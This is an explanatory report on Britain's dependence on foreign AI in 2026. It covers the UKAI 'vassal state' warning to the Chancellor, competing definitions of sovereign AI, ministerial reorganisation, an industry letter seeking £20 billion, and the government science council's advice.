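# The October 2026 warning that Britain could become an AI "vassal state"

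## Where Britain's AI comes from and what "sovereign AI" means

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to obtain, run and control the artificial intelligence (AI) it depends on. Britain makes some AI, but most of the leading models, chips and cloud services that its businesses and public bodies use come from foreign companies, chiefly American ones. The issue became more prominent in politics during 2026, and on 26 October UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, warned that the country could become a "vassal state". People in the debate generally agree that Britain depends on foreign AI, but they disagree about which parts of that dependence are dangerous and how much AI Britain would have to own to count as sovereign.

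### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers, which the industry calls the stack: energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. A doctor who dictates a letter to an AI assistant sees only the application. Underneath, a model turns the speech into text. A cloud provider, which rents out computing, storage and software from its data centres, runs the model on chips that consume electricity. If any of these suppliers fails or withdraws, the assistant can't produce the letter.

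Energy is the most domestic layer, because a data centre in Britain draws on the British grid whoever owns it. The usual difficulty is getting enough power. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) lists energy alongside processing power as a limit on the expansion of AI.

The difference between designing chips and making them matters a great deal. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* compares a chip designer to an architect and a manufacturer to a building firm. Designing a leading-edge chip costs roughly $50–100 million and manufacturing it costs about $100 million, but the factory costs about $20 billion. The best-known designers, including Nvidia, Intel and AMD, are American, as are the big technology companies that now design their own chips. The dominant manufacturer, TSMC, is Taiwanese. Britain has no leading-edge factory,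 but it has specialist plants for compound semiconductors and photonics (components that work with light). Multinationals such as Seagate and Vishay run some of these plants.

Britain is stronger in chip design. Arm, which has its headquarters in Cambridge, licenses processor designs that other companies build into their own products, including many of the most advanced AI chips, and it has begun producing a processor of its own. The UK government describes it as Britain's most valuable company. But the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and floated it in New York in 2023, so even the strongest British company in the AI supply chain is British only in some senses. Britain also has much younger firms, including Fractile, Olix, Lumai, Oriole Networks and Salience Labs. The hardware plan is largely meant to help firms like these get from prototype to first sale, which suggests they are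 far from displacing Nvidia.

Researchers at Oxford told Parliament that Britain's data centres hold significant computing capacity but that overseas companies own or control much of it (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*). In an April 2026 speech at a defence think tank, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute (the processing power used to train and run models), up from around 60% a year earlier (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Britain's public alternatives are supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn and Zenith in Cambridge. They serve researchers and selected start-ups, and Isambard-AI itself runs on Nvidia chips.

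Most organisations rent data-centre capacity through cloud providers, and the biggest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, are all American. The government does not plan to replace them. Its Sovereign AI Fund invests public money in British AI companies, but Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told the House of Lords on 1 June 2026 that the fund "is not designed to replace foreign cloud providers" or to make Britain self-sufficient (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She described the aim as reducing strategic dependence and securing a British stake in the AI economy.

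Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, are also largely American. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has said that the leading providers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American and that British companies probably license much of the technology instead of owning it (reported in Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). Much of the research nonetheless happens in London. Google DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, has its headquarters there, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have sizeable AI offices. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* counts all of these among the country's strengths. Ineffable Intelligence is a newer and more clearly British venture, founded by David Silver, formerly one of DeepMind's leading scientists. The government announced an investment in it in April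 2026.

British firms have the most opportunity in applications, where a company can build a product on someone else's model. The action plan's example is Wayve, which develops self-driving vehicles. Revenue figures for Britain's AI sector include foreign-owned companies, so the sector can be large even if the British-owned part is fairly small. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimated that AI companies in Britain had AI revenue of £23.9 billion, of which firms dedicated to AI earned £4.9 billion. Diversified companies, for which AI is one business among several, produced 96% of that year's growth, and Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added the most.

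### What the adoption figures can show

How much this matters depends partly on how many organisations use AI and how heavily. The ONS found that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the share was 49%. Including the smallest firms lowers the overall share to 29%, the headline figure in the ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026).

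The ONS also asked businesses how they obtained their AI. According to Koopman, 45% of those using AI relied on free software, 43% bought external or ready-made software and 12% developed their own. Businesses could report more than one method, so these figures are not shares of a whole, although they add up to 100%. Koopman concluded that little of the technology is built in-house "or in the UK at all". The figures support the claim about in-house development. The claim about the UK may well be true, but the survey cannot establish it because the ONS did not ask about the supplier's nationality. A firm that buys a legal research tool counts as a buyer of external software whether the supplier is in Leeds or California. A business that develops its own software may also still depend on an American model.

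The survey also measures how widely businesses have taken up AI better than how deeply. Only 10% of the AI-using businesses with at least 10 employees said they used it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per user has risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. On that evidence, most firms could probably carry on working if they suddenly lost their AI tools, so they depend on AI less than the 35% might suggest. But the figure may miss informal use. In a separate ONS survey, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education, and some of them may do so in ways their employer wouldn't report. The business survey was voluntary, and 38,637 businesses replied, 26.7% of those approached.

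More seriously, the survey behind the 35% figure excludes finance and insurance, energy supply, public administration and defence, and publicly provided health and education. These are the sectors where losing a foreign supplier would do the most harm.

Better statistics will take time. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, from September 2026, sets out plans for a separate set of accounts for AI, but lists residency and economic ownership among the problems yet to be resolved. Google DeepMind illustrates the difficulty because its research is in London but its owner is in California. The ONS also cannot yet separately identify investment in data centres or their output, although the government has designated them as critical national infrastructure, like energy and water supply.

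### Four meanings of sovereignty

Even with perfect statistics, people would still have to decide what to count. In this debate, they use "sovereignty" for at least four things: the location of data and machines, the ownership of the supplier, legal jurisdiction, and the practical ability to switch supplier or carry on alone. A London hospital might, for example, use an American company's model to summarise patient records and run it in a London data centre that an American cloud provider owns.

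If sovereignty means location, the hospital has little to worry about. Its records stay in Britain, and the supplier can promise data residency, meaning that it will store and process the data there. That promise is fairly easy to write into a contract and to check, but it doesn't determine who can switch off the machines.

The hospital fails on ownership because both its suppliers are American. Ownership determines where the profits go and whose board sets prices and terms of access.

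Jurisdiction is a separate issue from ownership. British data protection law applies to the hospital's records, but American law can also apply to the supplier. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), an MP pointed out that two American statutes, the Cloud Act and the Patriot Act, can compel American companies to hand over data they hold in Britain. The MP also warned that the American government can cut a British company off from American cloud services, software and AI tools by placing it on the "entity list", a register of restricted foreign organisations. Switching to a British supplier would not fully solve this, because American export rules can still apply to a British cloud company that uses American-designed chips. It is uncertain how American suppliers would behave under such pressure. Amazon Web Services and Palantir,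 an American data-analysis company, have repeatedly assured Britain that they are separate from the American government, but an interviewee told PoliticsHome that it was "not clear" they could stand apart from it.

The remaining meaning is practical and concerns whether the hospital could change supplier or manage without one. If its staff have tested a second model, kept the records in a format that other software can read and rehearsed working by hand, the hospital can keep working if a supplier withdraws, even if every supplier is foreign. If they have built everything around one company's product, it cannot, and a British supplier's bankruptcy would leave it just as stuck. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, similarly argues that a government that can use AI only on a single vendor's terms "has rented access", and that decisions made elsewhere can change those terms.

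The hospital could improve its position by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot easily take back a copy the hospital already has. Public First's *Capability, control and growth* bases its case on this point, and treats sovereignty as the practical ability to use AI "deeply and safely" rather than as ownership. Meta, which has released open models, commissioned the paper and has an obvious interest in its conclusion. The argument is still reasonable, though the hospital would also need chips, engineers to run the system, and somebody to produce the next version.

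Official definitions do not settle on any one of the four. Kendall said that for Britain AI sovereignty means "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in areas of national priority, and she rejected the idea of going it alone. She argued that a country has leverage, and is harder to cut off, if it supplies something its partners cannot do without. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reported that the Commons science and technology committee found shortcomings in that interpretation of sovereignty. Such leverage does not directly help the hospital, though it may make a foreign government hesitate to cut Britain off.

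Other definitions are stricter or looser. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) defines sovereignty as a nation's ability to develop, control and govern AI "according to its own priorities". A House of Commons Library briefing for MPs used a much looser definition from the consultancy Public Digital, based on an organisation's capacity to make informed choices over its digital future. In a debate on 10 March (Parallel Parliament, 2026), an MP complained that this definition would count choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre as sovereignty. It would, and the complaint is fair if the concern is American jurisdiction, but having a choice of two companies offers some protection against a technical failure at one of them.

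Britain has never formally adopted one meaning of "sovereign AI". The House of Lords Library noted in July 2026 that the country has no explicit strategy of digital sovereignty and has instead developed capabilities in particular areas, including AI, while relying on international collaboration. The previous Conservative government's "own-collaborate-access" framework for critical technologies allowed for different approaches to different technologies. Also in July 2026, MPs called for an "over-arching plan", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Without one, ministers can disagree about whether the same American data centre in Britain strengthens or weakens sovereignty.

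### The ministers and departments

The people responsible for these choices changed when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported that Burnham used his speech outside 10 Downing Street to commit to "using public procurement to back British industry". Public procurement is how government and public bodies buy goods and services.

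Burnham also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023 and which had run most AI policy since. Kendall, its last secretary of state, left the government. Her definition of sovereignty and the hardware plan both came from DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Science and innovation went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Government Digital Service, which works on modernising public services, went to the culture department.

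Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in two departments. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists semiconductors, data infrastructure and Sovereign AI among his duties in the business department, and AI strategy and public sector adoption among those in the Cabinet Office. He attends Cabinet, which he did not do as a junior minister at DSIT. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, he also leads a new AI Taskforce, whose chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham.

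Ministers present this as moving AI to the centre of government. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks the change is a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argues that DSIT could consider AI together with digital government and other technologies, whereas Narayan's responsibilities are now split between two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service. That is awkward for sovereignty, because the minister meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers does not run the body at the centre of the government's own digital services.

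He does not control the money either. John Healey does, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, or finance minister. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records that Burnham appointed Healey to the post. UKPOL's *New Ministers Appointed After Defence Resignation* reported that Healey had resigned as Defence Secretary the month before. In the Budget, normally once a year, the Chancellor tells the House of Commons how the government intends to tax, borrow and spend. Parliament must then pass the tax changes into law, while departments carry out the spending.

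## The UKAI warning to the Chancellor

On Monday 26 October 2026, two days before the Budget, UKAI urged Healey to put substantial funding behind a national strategy for sovereign AI. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, said that unless ministers acted at once, Britain could become a "vassal state", dependent on whichever foreign countries control the AI infrastructure its economy "increasingly relies on". Koopman (2026) reported the warning in the London business newspaper City AM, under the headline *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*.

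Flagg welcomed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI Hardware Plan, but called them "building blocks" and complained that "nothing joins them together". He said they would be "transformative" if joined up as a strategy. UKAI argued that successive funding announcements had failed to deal with the broader problem of Britain's reliance on foreign companies for its models, computing infrastructure and services. As evidence, it cited a Google Cloud outage six days earlier, which it said had affected banks, businesses and courts.

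The warning probably came too late to change the Budget. HM Treasury had already announced an AI package worth more than £600 million on Saturday 24 October (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), so ministers had presumably settled the main decisions. UKAI's statement makes more sense as a reply to that package and an early bid for future funding.

Press coverage has caused some confusion about the dates. In *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, published by the trade publication ITPro on the morning of 28 October, Woollacott (2026) wrote that UKAI wanted a plan in "next week's budget". Healey delivered the Budget that day and promised an approach to AI built on security and sovereignty, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). Woollacott also dates the action plan to summer 2024, when ministers commissioned it, but they did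 not publish it until January 2025.

### Who UKAI represents

Flagg co-founded UKAI and has started several AI businesses, according to *Tim Flagg*, a speaker biography from the events company Terrapinn. He previously worked for the BBC, NBC-Universal and the car-sharing company Zipcar, among others, and founded two education technology businesses. UKAI appears to date from 2024, based on Legal IT Insider's *UKAI to launch legal working group*, which names Fiona Phillips, a former head of legal at the bank UBS, as its chair.

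The biography describes UKAI as the only trade association for AI businesses across the UK. It is easily confused with techUK, which represents the wider technology industry. Small and medium-sized firms make up over 65% of techUK's membership, but it also speaks for "some of the most successful large enterprises in the world", according to techUK's *Become a member*. Some of those enterprises could lose business under a rule favouring British suppliers. UKAI is freer to ask for one because, as the news site BusinessCloud reported, it seeks policies that help British AI businesses in particular.

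UKAI says it represents more than 270 AI businesses, but not all of them build AI. The law firms Ashurst and Shoosmiths were the first members of its legal working group, and Ashurst said it was there to champion its clients' interests. Spencer West, another international law firm, joined later. IT Brief UK reported that Algomarketing, a marketing firm, had also become a member.

These members would gain different things from a sovereign AI strategy. A British chip designer would want grants and guaranteed orders. A law firm could expect work from any new procurement rules, whoever won the contracts. A start-up that sells software to hospitals would benefit if the health service favoured British bidders, even if its product ran on an American model in an American company's data centre. In that case, the hospital would remain just as exposed to a foreign supplier. A strategy could therefore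 please UKAI's members but do little for sovereignty, depending on which of them it helped.

UKAI also employs a public relations agency, Centropy, for work that includes media strategy and policy guidance. Flagg told BusinessCloud that the agency had secured UKAI "major media opportunities" within weeks. Trade bodies commonly hire such help. A commercial interest doesn't make a conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to check a phrase as quotable as "vassal state" against the evidence.

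### From dependence to vassalage

Flagg argues that Britain's economy relies on AI infrastructure that foreigners control, and infers that the countries controlling it gain power over Britain. He also says the government's existing measures do not work together, and concludes that Britain needs a single, funded strategy. The claim about reliance is a claim of fact, while the one about power is largely a prediction. Whether the measures work together is partly a question of fact and partly a judgement about how government should operate.

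Hardly anyone disputes that Britain relies on overseas technology. On the day of UKAI's warning, a minister said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). In June, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had called the country's over-reliance on a few major technology providers an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026, *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report*). The committee was writing about digital government in general, but AI services run on many of the same companies' clouds.

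The depth of the reliance is less certain, because few businesses in the ONS survey used AI extensively and the survey left out the sectors where a failure would do the most harm. Flagg's word "increasingly" is better supported, since the share of businesses using AI has risen steeply.

His inference about power is harder to support. Flagg spoke of countries, but the suppliers are companies. A foreign government that wanted to use them against Britain would need a legal means of making them withhold a service. It would also have to accept consequences such as lost sales for its own companies and a quarrel with an ally. The pressure would work only if Britain could not find a substitute before the damage became serious. The United States has the legal means in its entity list. Whether an American government would use it to extract something from Britain is much more speculative, and the answer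 may differ between administrations.

The Google outage illustrated the danger of relying on a small number of providers, but it showed almost nothing about the danger of relying on overseas ones. UKAI said it proved the danger of relying on a small number of overseas providers. When many organisations use one supplier, a single fault can stop all of them, which is known as concentration risk. The fault would have been no less disruptive if the supplier had been British. A bank worried about another outage needs a second provider, which could also be American, and a tested way of moving its work there.

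A better example came in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer in the world, days after launching them (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). The withdrawal was deliberate, and British customers had no say in it. This is closer to what people fear about dependence, although a worldwide shutdown is still different from a threat aimed at Britain.

Flagg's complaint that nothing connects the government's measures has support from organisations that don't represent members. In 2025 the Bennett School of Public Policy concluded that Britain has policy levers in several areas but that the gaps between them create vulnerabilities and strategic dependencies. It warned of "managed dependence" and recommended connecting research, industrial strategy and procurement. The House of Lords Library has also observed that Britain has no explicit digital sovereignty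 strategy.

"Nothing joins them together" is too strong if taken literally. The action plan recommended a sovereign AI unit, and that unit now runs the fund. Until July, one department, DSIT, was responsible for all three measures Flagg named. The complaint has become more persuasive since Burnham split that work between two departments.

Suppose the fund invests in a British company that makes software for reading medical scans. The action plan encourages hospitals to adopt AI, but their buyers prefer suppliers with many existing customers, and the company has none, so it cannot make a sale. A strategy could join the two measures by giving someone the job of finding the company a first customer. Freeing the same company from Nvidia's chips or an American cloud would take far more than coordination. A strategy could therefore plausibly be "transformative" for some British firms' prospects,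 but much less plausibly for the country's dependence as a whole.

The call for immediate action also rests on the assumption that waiting makes the problem worse. This seems reasonable, because an organisation that has spent years building its work around one company's product finds it harder to switch. But the same reasoning also supports cheaper steps, such as requiring public bodies to keep their data in formats that rival software can read.

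The phrase "vassal state" can mean two things here. A medieval vassal owed obedience to a lord, and during the Brexit negotiations some Conservative politicians used the term for a Britain that would follow European rules without helping to make them. In that sense, an AI vassal would be a country that gives way to a foreign government because it fears losing access to the technology. Flagg's example of an outage is not evidence that Britain is heading there. He used the phrase in a much weaker sense, for a state "dependent on" the countries that control the infrastructure. Britain arguably meets that standard already, at least for leading chips and models, so there would be no need to warn that it might happen. Flagg was fair to present vassalage as a risk rather than a fact, but the phrase goes well beyond the evidence UKAI offered for it.

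### What Flagg wanted in March

Flagg had sounded much calmer seven months earlier. In March 2026, he spoke after a House of Lords discussion among policymakers, companies, academics and investors, hosted by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. He said sovereign AI was "no longer an abstract idea about owning everything end to end". Greenberg's *UK Sovereign AI At Risk If British Firms Aren't Backed, UKAI Warns* reported his view that what mattered was whether Britain "retains real control over the AI systems it depends on". He wanted Britain to keep control of critical capabilities while continuing to work with global technology partners.

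The participants preferred to define sovereignty as control and resilience instead of self-sufficiency. They meant that Britain's dependence on someone abroad should not allow anyone to switch off, compromise or block access to critical systems. Greenberg and BusinessCloud attribute that definition to the participants, but Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Plans Fall Short Without Backing Home Firms, Warns UKAI* quotes Flagg saying almost the same sentence. The discrepancy matters little because Flagg, in undisputed remarks, also rejected the idea that Britain must own everything.

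In March, Flagg complained specifically about contracts. He asked whether British businesses were getting "real routes to revenue, reference customers and scale" or whether the country was "importing capability by default", according to City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*. A reference customer is one whose name reassures future buyers. Flagg argued that firms that could not win meaningful contracts at home would never grow large enough to compete abroad. Several people at the discussion thought that public procurement favoured big foreign vendors.

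Controlling critical systems and giving contracts to British firms are separate aims, but Flagg tends to treat them as one. A government could improve its control by hiring two foreign suppliers and practising switching between them, without paying a British company anything. The best reason for linking the aims is that a domestic alternative has to exist before anyone can switch to it, and companies without customers close. That reason applies to a firm that could take over an essential function, but not obviously to one that resells access to an American model.

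In October UKAI mostly repeated its March demand in stronger language. Flagg still wanted the government to help British AI companies and reduce the country's exposure to foreign decisions, and he did not call for self-sufficiency in his October remarks. The one substantial addition was a request that the Chancellor fund a national strategy covering the separate programmes. In March UKAI was still developing its recommendations, and its main grievance was procurement.

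Events between the two statements help to explain this. The government had started its fund, published the hardware plan and begun to address the complaint about contracts. Healey had launched the first competitions in a £100 million scheme to pay British AI firms to develop products for public services (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). UKAI could no longer say that ministers were offering British firms nothing, so it was more natural to criticise the lack of coordination.

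The public argument had also become more heated. In September Koopman had reported that the founder of GOV.UK, the government's website, was warning that Britain was "dangerously dependent" on foreign AI. Five weeks later she used the same phrase to summarise UKAI's position. The term "vassal state" was stronger than the warning City AM's readers had already heard.

The case for asking for more money is less clear. City AM's March article cited figures from the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, showing that Britain's top AI firms had raised over £20 billion in private capital and were together worth more than £45 billion. Those firms do not appear to be short of investors. Smaller ones may well be, but using public money to buy their products would address Flagg's March complaint better than investing more in companies that struggle to find customers.

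### The executives quoted alongside UKAI

City AM's headline attributed the October warning to "tech bosses". Woollacott quoted Charlotte Wilson, head of enterprise at the cyber security company Check Point, who took the strongest position of any executive besides Flagg. She dismissed "piecemeal funding announcements" as "tactical at best". Because of geopolitical uncertainty and attacks by hostile states, she wanted the defence budget to include a detailed strategy for how Britain would design and build AI tools to support its critical national infrastructure.

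Paying for the strategy from the defence budget would make it easier to favour British AI companies. International trade rules give governments more freedom to choose domestic suppliers when they buy for national security, so the Ministry of Defence could do this more easily than a hospital or a council. But AI would then compete for money with ships, aircraft and soldiers' pay. Defence funding would also leave out much of what worried UKAI, such as commercial banks' cloud contracts, which are not defence purchases.

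Check Point has its headquarters in Tel Aviv. It sells cyber security products, so it could gain from a programme to protect infrastructure whether or not the AI was British. Its head of public sector, Graeme Stewart, had also commented when UKAI set out its position in March, asking for security to be part of any sovereign AI strategy from the start.

Two other companies commented in March. Dmitry Tikhomirov, a vice-president of the Pennsylvania-based software services company EPAM, talked about how businesses should plan their use of AI without mentioning sovereignty. Raj Abrol, chief executive of Galytix, a London company that sells AI to financial institutions, argued for "home-grown AI" as a source of jobs and growth.

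Only Galytix has its headquarters in Britain. If ministers defined sovereignty by ownership, Check Point and EPAM would count as foreign suppliers that Britain should rely on less. Under the definition from the House of Lords discussion, both could help build a sovereign system, as long as Britain could keep it running without them.

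## The £20 billion letter and the advice of the government's science council

Technology executives had asked for a national plan before UKAI did. In late September 2026, they signed an open letter calling for at least £20 billion of support for sovereign AI over five years. On 19 October, a week before UKAI's warning, the public learned that the government's scientific advisers had recommended an AI sovereignty plan in July.

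### What the executives asked for

Cosine, a British AI lab, coordinated the letter to Burnham and Narayan. According to Koopman (2026), in *'Resilience or reliance'*, the signatories wanted ministers to treat AI as "strategic national infrastructure". They warned that countries without their own computing power, models and good procurement risked becoming "dependent on decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions determined elsewhere". This is close to what Flagg meant by a vassal state.

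The signatories asked the government to publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days, which would be 27 December if counted from 28 September, when Koopman reported the letter. They also wanted a ten-year strategy supported by all the main parties, to give companies more certainty when investing. A data centre takes years to plan and connect to the grid, and longer to pay for itself, while a Parliament lasts five years at most and DSIT lasted about three and a half. But no government can bind its successors, so an investor would probably trust a signed contract more than an agreed strategy.

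Most of the money was for infrastructure. According to *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026), the signatories wanted British computing power, electricity, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. They also sought changes to planning and energy policy, financial backing for British-led models, and a fast-track procurement route for urgent national priorities. This route would matter most to small companies, which can run out of cash while a department spends a year choosing a supplier. But officials would have less time to compare bids.

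The signatories also said that critical infrastructure should not rely on a single AI model or technology stack. This demand has the clearest connection to resilience of any they made, and it may well be the cheapest. An electricity network could comply by testing a second model and keeping it ready to take over. The two models would need to run on different clouds, because models in the same cloud can stop working at the same time. The rule would apply to British suppliers too, so a network that relied on Cosine alone would break it.

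### What £4 billion a year would mean

£20 billion over five years averages £4 billion a year. The total is 40 times the £500 million limit that ministers initially set for the Sovereign AI Fund. But the fund is public money, while the £20 billion combines public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment.

Public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment affect the public finances differently. With public investment, the government pays. With a procurement guarantee, it promises to buy something, such as a certain amount of computing time, from a supplier that must first build the means to provide it. The government pays only on delivery, and some of the money may replace what departments would otherwise have paid Amazon or Microsoft. With co-investment, the government and private investors both contribute, and the total may include both shares.

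The same £20 billion total could involve different amounts of government investment, as a made-up example shows. If it consisted of £6 billion of public investment, £6 billion of guarantees and £8 billion of co-investment shared equally with private investors, the government would invest £10 billion, or £2 billion a year. It would also have promised £6 billion of purchases, some of which it would have made anyway. If public investment made up £16 billion and guarantees the rest, the government would invest £3.2 billion a year before it bought anything.

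The figure of £4 billion a year therefore isn't enough to work out how the proposal would affect taxes or borrowing. It also isn't a forecast for any particular year, since construction spending tends to come in bursts.

The £20 billion figure also does not show what sovereignty would cost. In November 2025 the Bennett School of Public Policy put Britain's AI investment at about £2 billion and noted that France had announced more than €100 billion earlier that year. It concluded that Britain could not compete by matching other countries' spending. Even £20 billion would not change that, and much of it would go abroad, because buying computing power largely means buying American-designed chips. A British-owned data centre with Nvidia processors would protect its users if an American cloud provider withdrew, but its owner would still have to buy the next generation of chips from Nvidia.

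### Who signed

Koopman and Woollacott between them named eight companies among the signatories. Five of the eight belong to foreign groups.

| Company | Home of the controlling group | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Britain | AI tools for writing software |
| BT | Britain | Telephone and broadband networks |
| Kainos | Britain | Software and digital services, many of them for public bodies |
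| PA Consulting | United States (Jacobs) | Management and technology consultancy |
| HPE | United States | Servers and supercomputers |
| Telefónica Tech | Spain | Cloud and cyber security services |
| Leonardo | Italy | Helicopters and defence electronics |
| Sopra Steria | France | IT services and outsourcing |

Foreign ownership doesn't make these companies insincere. Leonardo, for instance, builds helicopters in Somerset. But a rule requiring British ownership would exclude them, along with Check Point and EPAM.

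Nearly all the signatories sell something that a £20 billion programme would need. BT could provide the networks, and the consultancies and IT firms could help departments use the systems. HPE, an American signatory, built Isambard-AI and could receive money meant for sovereign computing power. The signatories' agreement that Britain needs a large programme is therefore weak evidence that it does.

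Cosine has the most direct interest. Alistair Pullen and Yang Li founded it in 2022, and in April 2026 the government chose it as one of the first partners in its Sovereign AI programme, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026). In June, Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reported that the company was developing a model, Lumen Sovereign, which would be trained entirely on Isambard-AI with computing time from that programme. The signatories asked for public backing for British models in defence, cyber security and public services, which would help Cosine sell its own product.

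Cosine overstates that product's independence. *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) promises an AI capability with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but HPE built Isambard-AI, which runs on Nvidia chips. Once Cosine has trained the model, Britain could keep using it without American permission. That would be valuable, but training its successors would still require imported hardware.

Cosine also calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model. Tech.eu reported that Cosine's models had beaten those of OpenAI and Anthropic on coding benchmarks, but a company can excel at coding without matching its rivals in other areas. The Bennett School estimated that training an advanced foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products build on, now costs more than £1 billion, twice the initial size of the Sovereign AI Fund. A model that did a few sensitive jobs well could still be useful,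 and might be a more realistic aim.

Cosine has potential customers. In June it assembled a coalition for its Lumen Sovereign model, including HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and three companies that later signed the letter: BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech. According to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*, the companies signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model's uses, security requirements and governance. Their interest suggests that large organisations are worried about relying on American AI. But the memoranda are not orders, and it is much less clear that the companies will pay for a British alternative.

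### The missing customers

The Bennett School had described this problem seven months earlier. It said the government was funding supercomputers, research and partnerships to increase the supply of British AI, but not doing enough to create demand for it at home.

Its argument is roughly that public money helps a British team build something promising, but hospitals and departments want AI immediately and buy it from established companies, which are usually foreign. Without an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders allow a supplier to grow, the British team may close, move abroad or sell to an overseas owner. The government has then paid for the invention, foreign businesses get much of the benefit, and public bodies have become more attached to their existing suppliers. This is what the school meant by "managed dependence".

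The school argues that a government cannot avoid the problem by funding a British model and keeping it in reserve, because AI capabilities improve through use and cannot be "banked". This seems right. After three years in storage, the model would be far behind its rivals, and hardly anyone in the health service would know how to work with it. A country that wants a domestic alternative in an emergency needs people to use it beforehand.

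The evidence that weak demand is what holds British companies back is thinner. The school cited Tract, a British AI platform that closed after two years and whose founders called the home market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". They may have been right, but founders of a failed company have a reason to blame the customers. The school also drew on a July 2025 workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and policy. Participants listed using public institutions as anchor customers among the things that matter most for sovereignty and that Britain does badly, alongside computing power, model development, chip manufacturing and energy. The list records only the opinions of those invited, but public purchasing is the item on it that ministers could change soonest.

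The school suggested that public bodies consider whether each AI purchase builds British capability or deepens dependence. It also proposed tying public investment to commitments from institutions to adopt the results. It said agreements with American companies should require them to share knowledge and develop technology jointly, instead of only giving Britain access to their products. Ministers have little to enforce so far, because their memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia are not binding.

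Favouring British suppliers could also harm patients, because a hospital that buys a product to help its British maker may get a worse tool or pay more. A supplier with guaranteed orders has less reason to improve. The school acknowledged that economic efficiency and security can conflict, and ministers would have to decide how much extra to pay for a domestic alternative.

Mike Bracken, who founded the Government Digital Service, said in September that institutions rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis and instead "lose it one reasonable decision at a time", as Koopman reported. He thought the biggest risk for many organisations was gradually giving control away, rather than having it taken from them.

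This could happen in a town hall. The council buys an AI tool to summarise letters from residents, which saves time. A year later it extends the tool to housing cases, because the staff already know it. The two engineers who maintained the old system leave, and the council does not replace them, which saves their salaries. Each decision is sensible when the council makes it, but when the supplier doubles the price, nobody is left who could run anything else.

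Bracken's account explains why the problem the Bennett School describes persists. No buyer intends to make Britain dependent, and each would look foolish for refusing a better or cheaper product. The account also places more responsibility on British managers and less on foreign governments. A national plan would therefore help only if it changed what happens when someone in a hospital or town hall signs a contract.

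Bracken is a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, so he has a commercial interest too. He offered his point about crises as an observation and did not count cases. Sudden losses happen, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June showed, but they do the most harm to organisations that have already given up their alternatives. The gradual loss Bracken described would therefore make a sudden one worse.

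### What the council recommended

The Council for Science and Technology gives independent advice to the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It wrote to Narayan in July, so ministers had its advice about three months before the public did. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports the council's warning that, without "deliberate and urgent action", Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" instead of a country able to shape the technology.

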